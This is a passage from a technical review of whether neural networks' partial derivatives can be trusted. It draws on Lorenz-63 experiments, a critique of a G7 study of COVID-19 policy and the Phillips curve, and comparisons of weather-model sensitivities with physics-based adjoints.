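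Part of the pattern may also come from the error measure. The true slopes are larger in the corridor, so the same absolute error changes the angle less. If the true slopes are 2 and 0 and the network's are 2 and 0.2, the cosine error is 0.005. If the true slopes are 0.2 and 0 and the network's are 0.2 and 0.2, the cosine error is 0.29, although the second slope is off by 0.2 in both cases. Relative error is the right measure for finding which input matters most on a given date, but when predicting the effect of a small revision, an error of 0.2 is equally bad in both cases.

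#### What three variables can show

The experiment shows that a network can have an R² of 0.9999 and still have poor slopes in a large part of its normal range, so accurate forecasts do not guarantee accurate derivatives. The usual explanations do not apply, because the data contained no measurement noise, no variable was missing and the training sample was huge.

We can't infer from Lorenz-63 how large the slope errors would be in an economic forecast. Higgs and colleagues call it a best case, since nobody can calculate exact reference derivatives for a large real system. With a few hundred noisy observations and dozens of correlated lags, slopes would probably be much less accurate. But inflation may have nothing like the contrast between stable lobes and an unstable corridor in Lorenz-63. Full-scale weather models, which a later section covers, lie somewhere between Lorenz-63 and economic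 forecasts.

As in the previous section, correlated inputs are a problem here, even without noise. Changing x alone usually produces a state that the system never visits, so some of the slope errors probably concern changes that never happen.

### Learning the slopes as well as the values

Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy trained networks on the true derivatives as well as the values. In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy, 2024), they used several systems including Lorenz-63, but their networks learned a single step of 0.01 time units, which they then repeated thousands of times. The usual training loss is the squared error in the next state. Their alternative adds the squared error in the Jacobian:

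‖F_net(x) − F(x)‖² + λ‖J_net(x) − J(x)‖²

F is the true one-step map, J is its Jacobian, and λ sets the weight on the derivatives. The second term effectively removes a ripple like the one at the start of this section, because with e = 0.01 the ripple adds 0.00005 to the first term and 5,000λ to the second.

The researchers judged the networks by their long-run behaviour, including their *Lyapunov exponents*, the average rates at which small differences between states grow or shrink. Lorenz-63 has exponents of about 0.9, 0 and −14.5, so in one time unit a difference in the most unstable direction grows about 2.5 times and one in the most stable direction almost vanishes. The exponents are calculated by multiplying Jacobians along a path, so they are a direct test of the network's derivatives.

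| Network | Trained on | Distance between long-run distributions | Error in exponents | Error in average state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | Values | 18.97 | 9.70 | 15.22 |
| Feed-forward | Values and derivatives | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| ResNet | Values | 1.36 | 10.85 | 0.78 |
| ResNet | Values and derivatives | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Fourier neural operator | Values | 10.54 | 22.16 | 9.43 |
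| Fourier neural operator | Values and derivatives | 1.31 | 0.05 | 0.97 |

The distance in the third column is roughly how far the states in one simulation would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of states in the other. A ResNet is a network with shortcut connections between layers. A Fourier neural operator processes its input partly as waves.

Both kinds of training gave accurate one-step predictions, but training on derivatives cut the error in the exponents by a factor of several hundred or more. A ResNet trained on values alone reproduced the average state about as well as the feed-forward network trained on derivatives, but its exponents were badly wrong. So realistic long-run averages don't show that the slopes are correct either. Park and colleagues found the same with a random generative model, which matched the distribution of states well but gave the wrong value,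 −11.8, for the most stable exponent.

The value-trained network got the exponent of 0.9 roughly right but missed the exponent of −14.5. A likely reason is that differences in the most stable direction disappear so quickly that states in the training data hardly ever differ that way. But training on data from before the system had settled into its usual pattern still produced the wrong long-run statistics, so a lack of suitable data may be only part of the explanation.

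They also proved a theorem about when accurate derivatives lead to accurate long-run behaviour. If the network's values and derivatives stay close to the true ones along its own path, some true path stays close to it too. The network's long-run statistics are then right, provided this true path is typical. The proviso matters because, on a simple system called the plucked tent map, training on derivatives gave accurate derivatives but the wrong statistics. The theorem covers an idealised class of chaotic systems that excludes Lorenz-63.

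### Which remedies help

Training on derivatives is the most direct remedy, and its results on the Lorenz system are impressive. It suits a network that imitates a simulator or a known set of equations. Inflation forecasters can't use it, because they don't know the true slopes. It also takes a lot of computation in large systems. Park and colleagues tested a turbulent system with 127 variables, whose Jacobian has 16,129 entries at every training point. Their best derivative-trained network got more than half of the first 64 Lyapunov exponents right to within 10%, compared with two for the best network trained on values, but many were still wrong.

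A penalty on the Jacobian can be used without knowing the true slopes. The analyst adds the average squared slope to the training loss, which discourages ripples because they are steep, but also flattens real slopes. Suppose the true relationship is y = 0.5x plus noise, where x has a variance of 1. A linear model with a penalty of λ times its squared slope would learn a slope of 0.5/(1 + λ), which is 0.4 for λ = 0.25. Penalising curvature instead would leave this slope at 0.5, though it would still smooth out real thresholds. A ReLU network's second derivatives are useless for this, so a curvature penalty needs a smooth activation function or differences between slopes at neighbouring points.

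Smooth activations help only if the weights stay moderate. The ripple is smooth, and a softplus network with large enough weights can closely imitate the ReLU sawtooth. In Wu and Li's theorem, the limit on the weights matters as much as the choice of activation. Weight penalties and early stopping impose such a limit informally, but they also flatten the slopes.

**Smoothing after training** works for any network. Averaging the slope over a range of h on either side of a point gives the difference between the forecasts at the two ends, divided by 2h. If both forecasts are within e of the truth, the error in this average is at most e/h. With e = 0.01 and h = 0.5, the error is at most 0.02, even if the slope at the point is wrong by 100. Fan and colleagues prove a similar bound for average errors, with an added bias because the true slope varies within the range.

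Their simulations show that too much smoothing makes real effects harder to detect. They used the smoothed derivatives to test whether an input mattered, with 512 observations and a nonlinear relationship. As h rose from 0.1 to 2, the false-alarm rate of their simplest test fell from 9% to the intended 5%, but the share of real effects it detected also fell, from 88% to 70%. To choose h, they suggest fitting one network to most of the data and another to the rest, then picking the h at which the first network's smoothed slopes best predict the second's unsmoothed ones.

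**Ensembles** reduce only the errors that differ between networks, so they can't correct slopes that early stopping has flattened in every network. The spread between networks is still a useful warning, because if they give similar forecasts for a date but different slopes, the data probably don't determine the slope there.

When the true slopes are unknown, the analyst can still test the whole procedure on artificial data. Higgs and colleagues suggest using simplified models with known dynamics as references when there are no physical derivatives to compare with. An inflation forecaster could simulate series from a simple equation with a threshold, matching the length, noise and correlations of the real data, and train the same kind of network on them. If the network's slopes are wrong on the simulated data, the slopes from the real data don't deserve much trust. If they are correct, the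 procedure can at least recover relationships like the simulated one, though inflation may not follow such a relationship.

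## A worked case: pandemic policy and inflation in the G7

Higgs and colleagues could compare their network's derivatives with Lorenz's equations. Nobody has such equations for infections or inflation, so readers have to judge a network's derivatives by how the researchers produced them. Chronopoulos and colleagues (*Econometric Reviews*, 2026) forecast infections and inflation for the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US). They used partial derivatives to examine how well pandemic restrictions worked and how unemployment relates to inflation. An earlier version, *Deep Neural Network Estimation in Panel Data Models* (Chronopoulos, Chrysikou and colleagues, 2023), covered only the pandemic.

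### The pandemic forecasts

The ReLU network is *pooled*, so one function is fitted to all seven countries and data from a wave in Italy can inform the forecast of one in Canada. It predicts new COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people, as a seven-day average, 7, 14 or 21 days ahead. Its inputs are past cases, deaths, tests, the share of tests that are positive, the reproduction rate and three vaccination counts. Some versions add either the Oxford stringency index, which combines nine kinds of restriction into one score, or the nine measures separately.

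This makes 36 inputs with the index and 68 with the separate measures. Those totals require four lags of each series, but the 2026 article lists only three (7, 14 and 21 days). In 2023, Chronopoulos and colleagues also listed 28 days.

The data run from April 2020 to December 2022, and the forecasts start in February 2021. After each round of forecasts, the researchers add seven days of data, choose the network's size again (1 to 15 layers of 5 to 30 units) and retrain it. This is called an *expanding window*.

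They compare the network with three benchmarks. An AR(1) model predicts each country's cases from their own latest value. A linear panel model adds the other series and pools data from all seven countries. The third is the same kind of network trained on one country at a time, and its errors at seven days were 2.4 to 3.2 times as large as the AR(1)'s. The table shows typical errors (root mean squared errors) without policy data, divided by the AR(1)'s error, so a number below 1 is an improvement.

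| Country | Pooled network, 7 days | Linear panel, 7 days | Pooled network, 21 days | Linear panel, 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| France | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| Germany | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Italy | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| Japan | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| UK | 0.89 | 1.03 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| US | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.08 |

The pooled network did very well at 21 days. Part of its advantage may come from forecasting each horizon directly, while the linear models iterate one day at a time. Chronopoulos and colleagues describe large gains over the linear models at all three horizons, but the linear panel model beat the network at seven days in Germany and Japan.

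How well the network compares with the linear panel model depends heavily on how the linear model is set up. In 2023, the linear model always used 28 lags, and its seven-day error for Japan was 0.373, against 0.135 for the network. In 2026, the researchers chose the number of lags from the data. The linear model's error fell to about 0.110, while the network's barely changed, at 0.136.

The results also depend on the period. From May 2022, the AR(1), which has only one input, forecast more accurately than the pooled network at the seven-day horizon in all seven countries. In the UK and the US, its error was less than a third of the network's. The seven-day slopes for those months therefore describe forecasts that were less accurate than the AR(1)'s.

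### Do policy data improve the forecasts?

To test whether policy data help, Chronopoulos and colleagues divide the pooled network's error with policy data by its error without them.

| Country | Overall index, 7 days | Nine measures, 7 days | Nine measures, 14 days | Nine measures, 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| France | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Germany | 1.03 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
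| Italy | 1.23 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Japan | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| UK | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| US | 1.31 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The overall index made seven-day forecasts worse in five countries. The nine separate measures reduced the error in every country at every horizon, by 3% to 17%. Of these 21 reductions, 15 are statistically significant at the 10% level and seven at the 5% level. The researchers conclude that policy was effective, as long as the model estimates each measure's weight from the data.

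The table is fairly good evidence that the nine measures contain information about future cases, which is what Granger causality requires. It does not show that the policies worked. Officials may tighten rules because they expect a wave, in which case the rules would help predict cases even if they had no effect on them. An effective policy may also fail to improve forecasts. If a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees in any weather, the heater's output doesn't help predict the room's temperature, even though the heater keeps the room warm.

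Statistical significance is also a poor measure of how well a policy worked. Chronopoulos and colleagues call policy least effective at seven days in Canada and Italy because the reductions there are not significant, even though Italy's reduction is the largest in the G7.

The 31% increase in the US error suggests that the results are noisy. An ideal forecaster would ignore a useless input, so the increase must come from imperfect training or from patterns that did not last. If one extra series can raise the error that much, luck could also account for part of a 15% improvement. The linear panel model, which has no random starting weights, never improved by more than about 5% with the nine measures. That may be because it can't represent nonlinear effects, or because the network's gains are partly due to luck. Training both versions of the network with many random seeds would help to separate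 these explanations.

### What the slopes look like

The forecast comparisons cannot show whether stricter rules are associated with more or fewer cases, so the researchers use derivatives. They report that stricter policy, as measured by the overall index, mostly lowers the forecast. In most countries, the derivatives are most negative in late 2021 and early 2022, when the Omicron variant was spreading, but Japan's are most negative in late summer 2022. Italy's derivatives are relatively small.

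School closures also have mostly negative slopes, which get steeper as the horizon lengthens and are steepest in Italy. In the UK, however, the slopes are positive early in the pandemic. Workplace closures lower the seven-day forecast in most countries, especially Canada and the UK, but the slopes at 14 and 21 days are mixed. The 2023 version named Germany and the UK, rather than Canada and the UK, as the standout countries.

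Chronopoulos and colleagues give two accounts of the timing that seem to conflict. In the introduction, they put the strongest effects two to three weeks after a policy change, but when they discuss the overall index, they write that policy is "more effective at containing the spread of COVID-19 after 7 days". They may mean "later than seven days". Their plots fit that interpretation, since the scale for the seven-day slopes goes down to only about −0.04, compared with −0.10 at 14 days and −0.08 at 21. But each horizon has its own network, so the difference may not be a real delay.

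The researchers' statements about how the slopes changed are harder to reconcile. They write that policy became less effective from mid-2021 as vaccination spread, yet they also date the strongest effects to late 2021 and early 2022. Both could be true if effectiveness peaked briefly during a generally weaker period, but in the abstract they report only that it declined as immunity strengthened.

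It is also unclear which networks produced the earliest slopes. The researchers say they compute the derivatives for each window of the forecasting exercise, which starts in 2021, but the plots go back to 2020. If the 2020 slopes came from the first network, the positive UK result shows how a network trained partly on later data responds to conditions in 2020.

### Scaled units and changing networks

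The changing scale of the data could produce much of the apparent decline. In every window, the researchers redo the min-max scaling of each country's cases and policy measures, using the lowest and highest values so far. A slope of −0.05 therefore means going from the loosest policy to the strictest would lower the forecast by 5% of the range of cases seen so far, if the slope stayed constant.

Suppose that closing schools always prevents 5 cases per 100,000. If cases have ranged from 0 to 100, the slope is −0.05. After a wave that takes cases to 500, the slope is −0.01, even though closures prevent as many cases as before. Omicron caused a similar jump in several countries around January 2022. Chronopoulos and colleagues report that the effects of school closures became much more modest at that time.

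This does not prove that the policies stayed equally effective. Closures might prevent a fixed share of infections, and so more cases in a larger wave. Readers can't tell from the scaled plots which is true, but the researchers could easily convert the slopes to cases per 100,000.

The same problem affects comparisons between countries. By the end of the sample, cases had peaked at roughly 500 per 100,000 in France and 100 in Canada, so a slope of −0.05 represents about 25 cases per 100,000 in France and 5 in Canada. Japan's stringency index also varied much less than the others, so going from its loosest policy to its strictest was a smaller change. The researchers use ordinary min-max scaling, in which a single extreme value can change the whole scale, although they call it rank-normalisation and say that it limits the influence of extreme values.

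*Researchers' Degrees-of-Flexibility and the Credibility of Difference-in-Differences Estimates* re-examines research on how pandemic policies changed people's social distancing. Small changes in the outcome variable or its transformation led to large and sometimes contradictory changes in the estimates, which is a reason to take such choices seriously.

Retraining, unlike rescaling, can reverse the sign of a slope. The 60-day moving averages in the plots mix eight or nine networks and blur the dates of any change, making it harder to tell whether policy weakened before or after Omicron arrived.

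The plots have no confidence bands. Chronopoulos and colleagues say that no rigorous method exists, especially for penalised networks. They mention a bootstrap that Kapetanios and Kempf developed in 2022 and leave its extension to panels for future research. Their account of the theory is fair, but the main results come from networks without a penalty on the weights, and reporting the spread across random seeds would have given readers at least a rough idea of the training noise.

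Differences between countries need careful interpretation because all seven share one function. As the researchers define the model, two countries with the same scaled inputs have the same slope. Italy's lines can differ from Canada's because its cases, vaccinations and policies differed, but the model does not separately estimate how Italians responded to a given rule. The researchers suggest adding country-specific functions in future work. They tried this in 2023, and the forecasts were less accurate than those of the purely pooled network.

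### Policies that arrive together

Governments across the G7 often closed schools and workplaces at the same time (correlation 0.72), and often cancelled public events when they closed workplaces (0.81). Training can therefore divide the measures' combined effect on the forecast among them in many ways. Chronopoulos and colleagues acknowledge this and advise readers not to over-interpret the slope for each measure. They also suggest that further policy changes in the following weeks may explain the mixed results for workplace closures.

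Each derivative also describes a school closure recorded in a single week, but rules usually stay in force for weeks. The sum of the derivatives over several lags better describes a policy that lasts.

Even a one-level change in policy is too large for a derivative to describe reliably. The Oxford data record school closures on a whole-number scale from 0 (no measures) to 3 (all schools must close). If all four levels have occurred in a country, each step is a third of the scaled range. It would make more sense to change the recorded level from 2 to 3 in the relevant weeks and run the network again.

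### Governments that react to infections

The most serious obstacle to a causal interpretation is that governments tightened rules when infections were rising. Chronopoulos and colleagues use lagged policies to reduce this problem, but officials may have set those earlier policies knowing that a wave was coming.

Evidence from Costa, Rohleder and Bozorgmehr (2024), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 incidence and deaths*, suggests that lags of one to three weeks may be too short. They studied 32 European countries and combined policies that usually occurred together into a few scores. For the first wave, they related deaths to a score for restrictions on movement, public transport and events:

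| Age of the restrictions | Change in deaths for each extra point on the score |
|---|---|
| Same day | +12.4% |
| 21 days | +3.7% |
| 35 days | +0.8% |
| 49 days | −0.6% |

Restrictions were associated with more deaths for five weeks and fewer afterwards, probably because governments imposed them as outbreaks grew and deaths followed from infections that had already happened. Costa and colleagues found these associations even after controlling for the change in cases over the previous week. The same score had a significant negative association with cases, which respond sooner than deaths, only at 28 and 35 days.

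Governments reacting to rising infections could explain the positive slopes for early school closures in the UK. The same reaction could explain the slopes for stay-at-home orders, which the G7 study plots in its appendix but does not discuss in the main text. These reach about 0.10 at 21 days but fall no lower than about −0.02. Read as causal effects, the positive slopes would mean that the orders spread the virus. An analyst who rejects that conclusion can't accept the negative slopes for school closures just because they look more sensible, since the same networks produced both.

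Negative slopes can also be misleading. When Omicron produced record case numbers, many governments had looser rules than in earlier waves. The inputs include the reproduction rate but not the variant in circulation, so a network could learn to associate loose rules with high case numbers even if the variant was responsible. Policy would then appear most effective during Omicron, which is the pattern the overall index shows.

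The pooled correlation between cases and stringency is −0.20, which fits this explanation. The correlation is weak, and its negative sign means that stricter policy tended to go with fewer cases. Chronopoulos and colleagues instead describe it as high and say that it shows governments tightening policy as cases rose.

The accuracy results also don't support the claim that the policies became less effective. The nine measures cut forecast error by a larger percentage after April 2022 than before in every country except Canada, at all three horizons. In the US, for example, they cut the seven-day error by 13% before and 28% after. The researchers write that the gains were often stronger in the earlier period, but their appendix mostly shows the opposite. Policy data can become more useful for prediction while the slopes get smaller, so neither trend reliably shows whether the policies worked.

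### Inflation and unemployment

The *Phillips curve* is the tendency for inflation to be lower when unemployment is higher, because weak demand holds down wages and prices. Economists have long disagreed about how strong and stable it is. Chronopoulos and colleagues use the pooled network to forecast quarterly inflation one, two, four and eight quarters ahead. The inputs are current inflation, core inflation (a stand-in for expected inflation), energy inflation and the change in the unemployment rate. The data start in 1995 and the forecasts cover 2007 to 2024.

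The network's one-quarter-ahead errors were 35% to 56% smaller than the AR(1)'s in every country except Japan, where they were 8% larger. But the AR(1) was a weak benchmark. Its typical error for the US was 1.29 standard deviations of past inflation, while always predicting the average would give an error of about one standard deviation if inflation were no more variable than before.

Pooling seems to have helped mainly after 2019. Outside Japan, the pooled network beat the single-country networks in 19 of 24 comparisons over the full period, but in only 14 of 24 when the evaluation ends in 2019. For Japan, by contrast, the pooled forecasts one quarter ahead beat both the AR(1) and the single-country network before the pandemic, but were too high afterwards because Japanese inflation rose less than inflation elsewhere.

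The slope for unemployment changes sign over time and differs between countries. A rise in unemployment strongly lowered the inflation forecast after the global financial crisis, and often did so in the quieter years before the pandemic. It raised the forecast in the early stages of the financial crisis and in the first couple of years after the pandemic began. The slopes at longer horizons are similar.

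Chronopoulos and colleagues interpret this as an unstable Phillips curve. They suggest that other factors, such as supply shocks, mattered more to the inflation surge than unemployment, and they don't claim that unemployment caused it. They also cite research suggesting that job openings are a better guide to the US labour market than unemployment alone. This interpretation is more cautious than their interpretation of the pandemic slopes, and it fits earlier research on the Phillips curve.

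The slopes could be unstable for reasons other than a changing economy. A fixed, curved relationship would have different slopes at different levels of inflation, which is how one pooled function can give different slopes for different countries in the same quarter. The small sample, with at most 336 country-quarters before the first forecast, could also make the slopes unstable, and there are again no confidence bands.

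The unusual quarters of 2020 could also strongly influence the positive slope. US unemployment jumped by about nine percentage points in the second quarter, and prices, which had just fallen, rebounded in the third. A network trained on these data might learn that a rise in unemployment precedes higher inflation. Retraining it without 2020 would show how much of the slope depends on that episode.

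The choice of inputs also limits the comparison with a textbook Phillips curve. The network receives the change in unemployment, while the textbook curve usually uses its level. The derivative also holds current core inflation fixed, so it excludes any effect unemployment has already had on core prices.

The simulation test from the previous section would help here. If the slopes often changed sign in artificial data generated with a constant Phillips curve, the plots for the real data would be weak evidence that the curve itself is unstable.

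### Checks that would strengthen the findings

The researchers could make several improvements with the data and networks they already have:

- Plot the pandemic slopes in cases per 100,000, and repeat the analysis with the growth rate of cases as the outcome.
- Apply one network, with fixed scaling, to every date.
- Show the spread across random seeds, and bootstrap blocks of dates that keep all seven countries together.
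- Raise the policies that governments usually combined by one realistic step, keep them there for several weeks, and report the change in the forecast.
- Replace the nine policy series with the same series shifted by several months. If the shifted data improve the forecasts as much as the real data, the gains say little about policy.

These checks would show whether the slopes are stable and how large they are, but governments' reactions could still distort the slopes. *Estimating the causal impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 spread* (Guski, Botz and Fröhlich, 2025) addresses this problem using the same Oxford policy records for seven EU countries. It predicts the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, which doesn't automatically grow with the size of a wave. Its recurrent network learns a summary of past conditions that predicts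 infections but contains as little information as possible about whether a policy is in force. The paper then compares the network's predictions with the policy switched on and off, instead of taking a derivative.

For Germany's second wave, they estimated that school closures would lower the reproduction number by 0.19, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.20. The estimate passed a placebo test in which they shifted the policy dates and retrained the network. However, the interval doesn't account for unmeasured causes, and they warn that part of one policy's estimated effect may be due to others imposed at the same time. They did not pool data across countries because the same policy code can mean different things in different places.

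Guski and colleagues also check whether the data contain comparable periods with and without each policy. For restrictions on movement within Germany, none of the second-wave estimates passed this check. The G7 study would benefit from the same check, because a network can produce a slope for school closures even if no country kept its schools open in similar conditions.

The most convincing evidence would come from restrictions that governments imposed for reasons unrelated to local case numbers. *Short, stringent lockdowns halted SARS-CoV-2 transmissions in Danish municipalities* examines one such case, in which the authorities locked down an area because they feared a new variant would undermine vaccination. If a forecasting network's response to stricter policy matched what happened there, we could be more confident that its slopes estimate an effect.

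## Checking weather models' derivatives against physics

Weather forecasters can sometimes compare a neural network's derivatives with independent ones from the physics-based models they still run. These models compute the weather from equations for the motion, heat and moisture of the air, and meteorologists have written adjoints, which are programs that calculate derivatives, for some of them. Neural networks now beat physics-based models at many kinds of global forecast, and automatic differentiation supplies the networks' derivatives. Researchers can therefore compare sensitivity maps from both kinds of model for the same storm.

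The physics-based map can also be wrong, because it contains the derivatives of another model. *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) points out that whoever writes an adjoint by hand also has to decide how to treat processes that switch on and off. Still, agreement between two models built in such different ways is better evidence than either map alone.

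### How the comparison works

1. Choose a single number to explain, such as the average wind energy over a bay 36 hours ahead.
2. Run both models forward and carry the derivative of that number back to the initial conditions. Each model then has a map for every variable and height, with a slope at each location.
3. Compare the maps. The large slopes should be in the same places, with the same signs and similar sizes.
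4. Change the initial state slightly, following the pattern of the network's map, and rerun the network to see whether the forecast responds as predicted. Then repeat with the opposite change.

If the response is close to linear, the two reruns in step 4 should change the forecast by equal and opposite amounts. Curvature shifts both changes in the same direction, so half their sum measures it. For example, half the sum is zero for changes of +70 and −70, and 20 for changes of +70 and −30.

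A network can pass this perturb-and-rerun check and still have the wrong derivatives, as the heated-fluid experiment showed. Chen and colleagues compared their four networks with the adjoint of the equations that generated the training data, so any disagreement had to come from the networks.

Agreement between each network's sensitivity map and the true map was measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same pattern. The best network averaged about 0.8, another about 0.5 and the remaining two about 0.3. In three of the four networks, the average error was larger than the true map, so a map of zeros would have had a smaller error. The network with the second most accurate forecasts had sensitivities no better than those of the network with the least accurate forecasts.

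Comparisons for real weather are harder to interpret because the network and the physics-based model usually differ in resolution, variables and starting data, and any of these could make their maps differ.

### Cyclone Xynthia

The storm Xynthia killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) examined the storm with SFNO, a network that predicts 73 weather variables six hours ahead on a quarter-degree grid. They ran SFNO for six steps and differentiated the average kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay at 36 hours. They compared the results with sensitivities that Doyle and colleagues had published in 2014, from the adjoint of COAMPS, a regional physics-based model.

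Both methods pointed to a filament of moist air about 40 kilometres wide, stretching from west of the Azores towards Portugal. It lay inside an atmospheric river, a long band of air that carries moisture out of the tropics. Adding moisture to the filament would strengthen the winds over the bay a day and a half later, and so would removing moisture on either side of it. The winds therefore depended on the sharpness of the moisture contrast as well as the amount of moisture. The maps for the north–south wind also shared an S-shaped pattern west of Portugal. SFNO's maps were blurrier, with lower peaks.

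For the perturb-and-rerun check, the researchers scaled the changes to match typical errors in the initial conditions, at most about 1 metre per second for wind and 1 kelvin for temperature. Adding this pattern of changes raised the storm's kinetic energy, which exceeded 200 m²/s², by up to 70 m²/s². Subtracting the pattern lowered it by up to the same amount, so the response was close to linear over 36 hours. When they moved the pattern 20 degrees west, into an area of low sensitivity, the forecast hardly changed. They judged the response by its direction, location and symmetry, which is a less demanding test than comparing its size with the total predicted by the slopes.

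SFNO's wind forecast was also sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere, but Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical reason for this. They suggest that the network may have learned a spurious correlation. Rerunning the network with perturbed inputs can't rule this out, because the forecast will change as the slopes predict whether or not the correlation is spurious.

SFNO also relied heavily on geopotential, which describes the height of surfaces of equal pressure. Geopotential is closely tied to temperature and surface pressure in the real atmosphere, and COAMPS calculates it from other variables. SFNO takes it as a separate input, so training can split a response between geopotential and temperature in many ways, as with the correlated lags discussed earlier. This may help explain why changing the initial state altered surface pressure less in SFNO than in COAMPS.

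Baño-Medina and colleagues call the comparison "purely qualitative". The two models started from different estimates of the atmosphere and used different grids. Some maps compare related but different variables, such as relative humidity in one model and specific humidity in the other. Xynthia was also in SFNO's training data, although it made up only 0.01% of the samples. The shared filament is still hard to dismiss as a coincidence, but one storm can't show how often such agreement occurs.

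Their paper also states that backpropagation "does not assume linear perturbation growth", which they present as an advantage over adjoints. This is misleading for a single gradient, because both methods follow a nonlinear forecast and give its slopes for tiny changes. A network's slopes are easier to compute for a ten-day forecast, however.

### Exact derivatives, unphysical patterns

Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024) reached a much less favorable conclusion in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*. They studied two Google models, using the adjoint of MPAS-A, a physics-based model, as the reference. GraphCast is entirely a neural network, while NeuralGCM combines a conventional solver for air motion with networks for processes such as cloud formation.

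They first checked GraphCast's derivatives numerically. As they made the changes to the initial state smaller, the actual change in the forecast approached the change the derivatives predicted. They also computed one quantity in two ways, by carrying a change forward through the model and by carrying a sensitivity backward, and the results agreed to 15 digits. The software was therefore differentiating GraphCast correctly.

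Next, they changed the west–east wind at a single point in the core of a jet stream and used the derivatives to follow the effect for six hours. In MPAS-A, the disturbance moved downstream. GraphCast also had a downstream response, though with the opposite sign at the height of the jet. Its most striking feature was a strong signal that remained at the original point, even though air moving at 50 metres per second would travel about 1,100 kilometres in six hours.

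GraphCast's design may contribute to this. It predicts the change over six hours and adds it to the current state, so a disturbance at one point carries over into the forecast unless the network has learned to subtract it. Training does little to teach the network this for a disturbance confined to a single point, because such disturbances hardly ever occur in real weather.

Working backwards from the temperature at the same point, they found further problems:

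- The forecast should have been sensitive to temperatures upstream, as it was in MPAS-A. GraphCast's temperature map was blank except at the point itself.
- The wind map had a realistic upstream pattern but was noisier, especially in the vertical.
- The sensitivities to humidity were about ten times as strong as in MPAS-A.

NeuralGCM did have upstream sensitivities, probably because of its conventional solver, but they were noisy at several heights. Tian and colleagues suspect that its neural components caused the noise. They published a version of the study in *Geophysical Research Letters* in 2026, with a subtitle that refers to "fundamental limitations" in these derivatives.

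The humidity result is the least certain. MPAS-A's adjoint leaves out convection and radiation, which are hard to differentiate. Moisture affects the weather largely by condensing and releasing heat, so some of the tenfold difference could come from these omissions. They don't explain the signal stuck in the jet stream.

### Why the verdicts differ

| | Baño-Medina and colleagues | Tian and colleagues |
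|---|---|---|
| Network | SFNO | GraphCast and NeuralGCM |
| Physics-based reference | COAMPS, including clouds and convection | MPAS-A, without convection or radiation |
| Quantity explained | Average wind energy over a bay | Temperature at one point |
| Lead time | 36 hours | 6 hours |
| Main question | Are the patterns physically plausible? | Are the derivatives good enough for data assimilation? |

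The choice of network is probably not the whole explanation. Doyle and Lloveras (2026), in *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, report correlations of 0.7 or more between machine-learning and physics-based sensitivities in over 100 cases, which is much broader evidence than one storm. The example they show uses GraphCast. But a correlation of 0.7 means the two sensitivity maps share only about half their variance. Correlation also ignores overall size, so a map with every slope ten times too large could still have a correlation of 1.

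The choice of quantity to explain probably matters more. The Bay of Biscay average covers about 500 grid points. If each point's sensitivity map contained independent noise, averaging would keep the shared pattern and make the noise about 22 times smaller than in a single point's map. The longer lead also gives a developing storm time to amplify the sensitivities that matter, whereas six hours is a single step for GraphCast.

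The two studies also applied different standards, and their findings overlap more than their conclusions. Baño-Medina and colleagues found one signal they couldn't explain, and Tian and colleagues found a realistic upstream pattern in GraphCast's wind map. A stray signal does little harm when looking for the source of a storm, but it can do more in *data assimilation*, which combines a short forecast with new observations to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. Some data assimilation systems use the derivatives to calculate how much each observation should change the initial conditions, so a false sensitivity can put a false correction into the next forecast.

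In *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues (2026) used a working assimilation system to test how GraphCast handles small differences between starting states. The system runs 20 forecasts from slightly different starting states and uses the differences between the forecasts to estimate how errors in one place relate to errors in another. One version of the system used MPAS for these 20 forecasts and the other used GraphCast, while both used MPAS for the main forecast.

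Over a month of real observations, the GraphCast version was at least as accurate at most heights. It did worse near GraphCast's upper boundary, about 20 kilometres up, where the researchers had to extrapolate its output and spurious sensitivities may also have contributed. Tian and colleagues had warned that unphysical responses could spoil this kind of ensemble. That mostly didn't happen here, perhaps because the 20 starting states differed in broad, realistic patterns across many variables. The experiment never used GraphCast's derivatives, so it supports using the network for realistic changes but doesn't show that its response to a change at one point is physically correct.

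Doyle and Lloveras computed five-day GraphCast sensitivities for Storm Pedro, which hit western Europe in February 2026. The patterns tilted upstream with height, as they do in physics-based adjoints. Doyle and Lloveras consider GraphCast's gradients valid beyond ten days, but they also say that physics-based adjoints can't reach that far ahead. The adjoints therefore can't provide an independent check at the lead times where GraphCast's gradients offer the most new information.

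### Tracing a forecast back to observations

GraphDOP, a network from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), forecasts directly from observations, without first estimating the state of the atmosphere. Its sensitivities therefore refer to individual satellite and weather-station measurements. Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP*, used these sensitivities to study the remains of Hurricane Martin, which reached Ireland on 8 November 2022.

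Differentiating the forecast of surface pressure over Ireland with respect to satellite measurements of water vapour shows which measurements influenced it most. For the 24-hour forecast, these lay slightly west of Ireland, where the storm was at the time. For the 48- and 72-hour forecasts, they lay further west, around the low-pressure systems over the Atlantic. The forecast temperature on the remote Kerguelen Islands depended mostly on measurements to the west, where the prevailing wind comes from. That pattern was weak early in training and became clear later.

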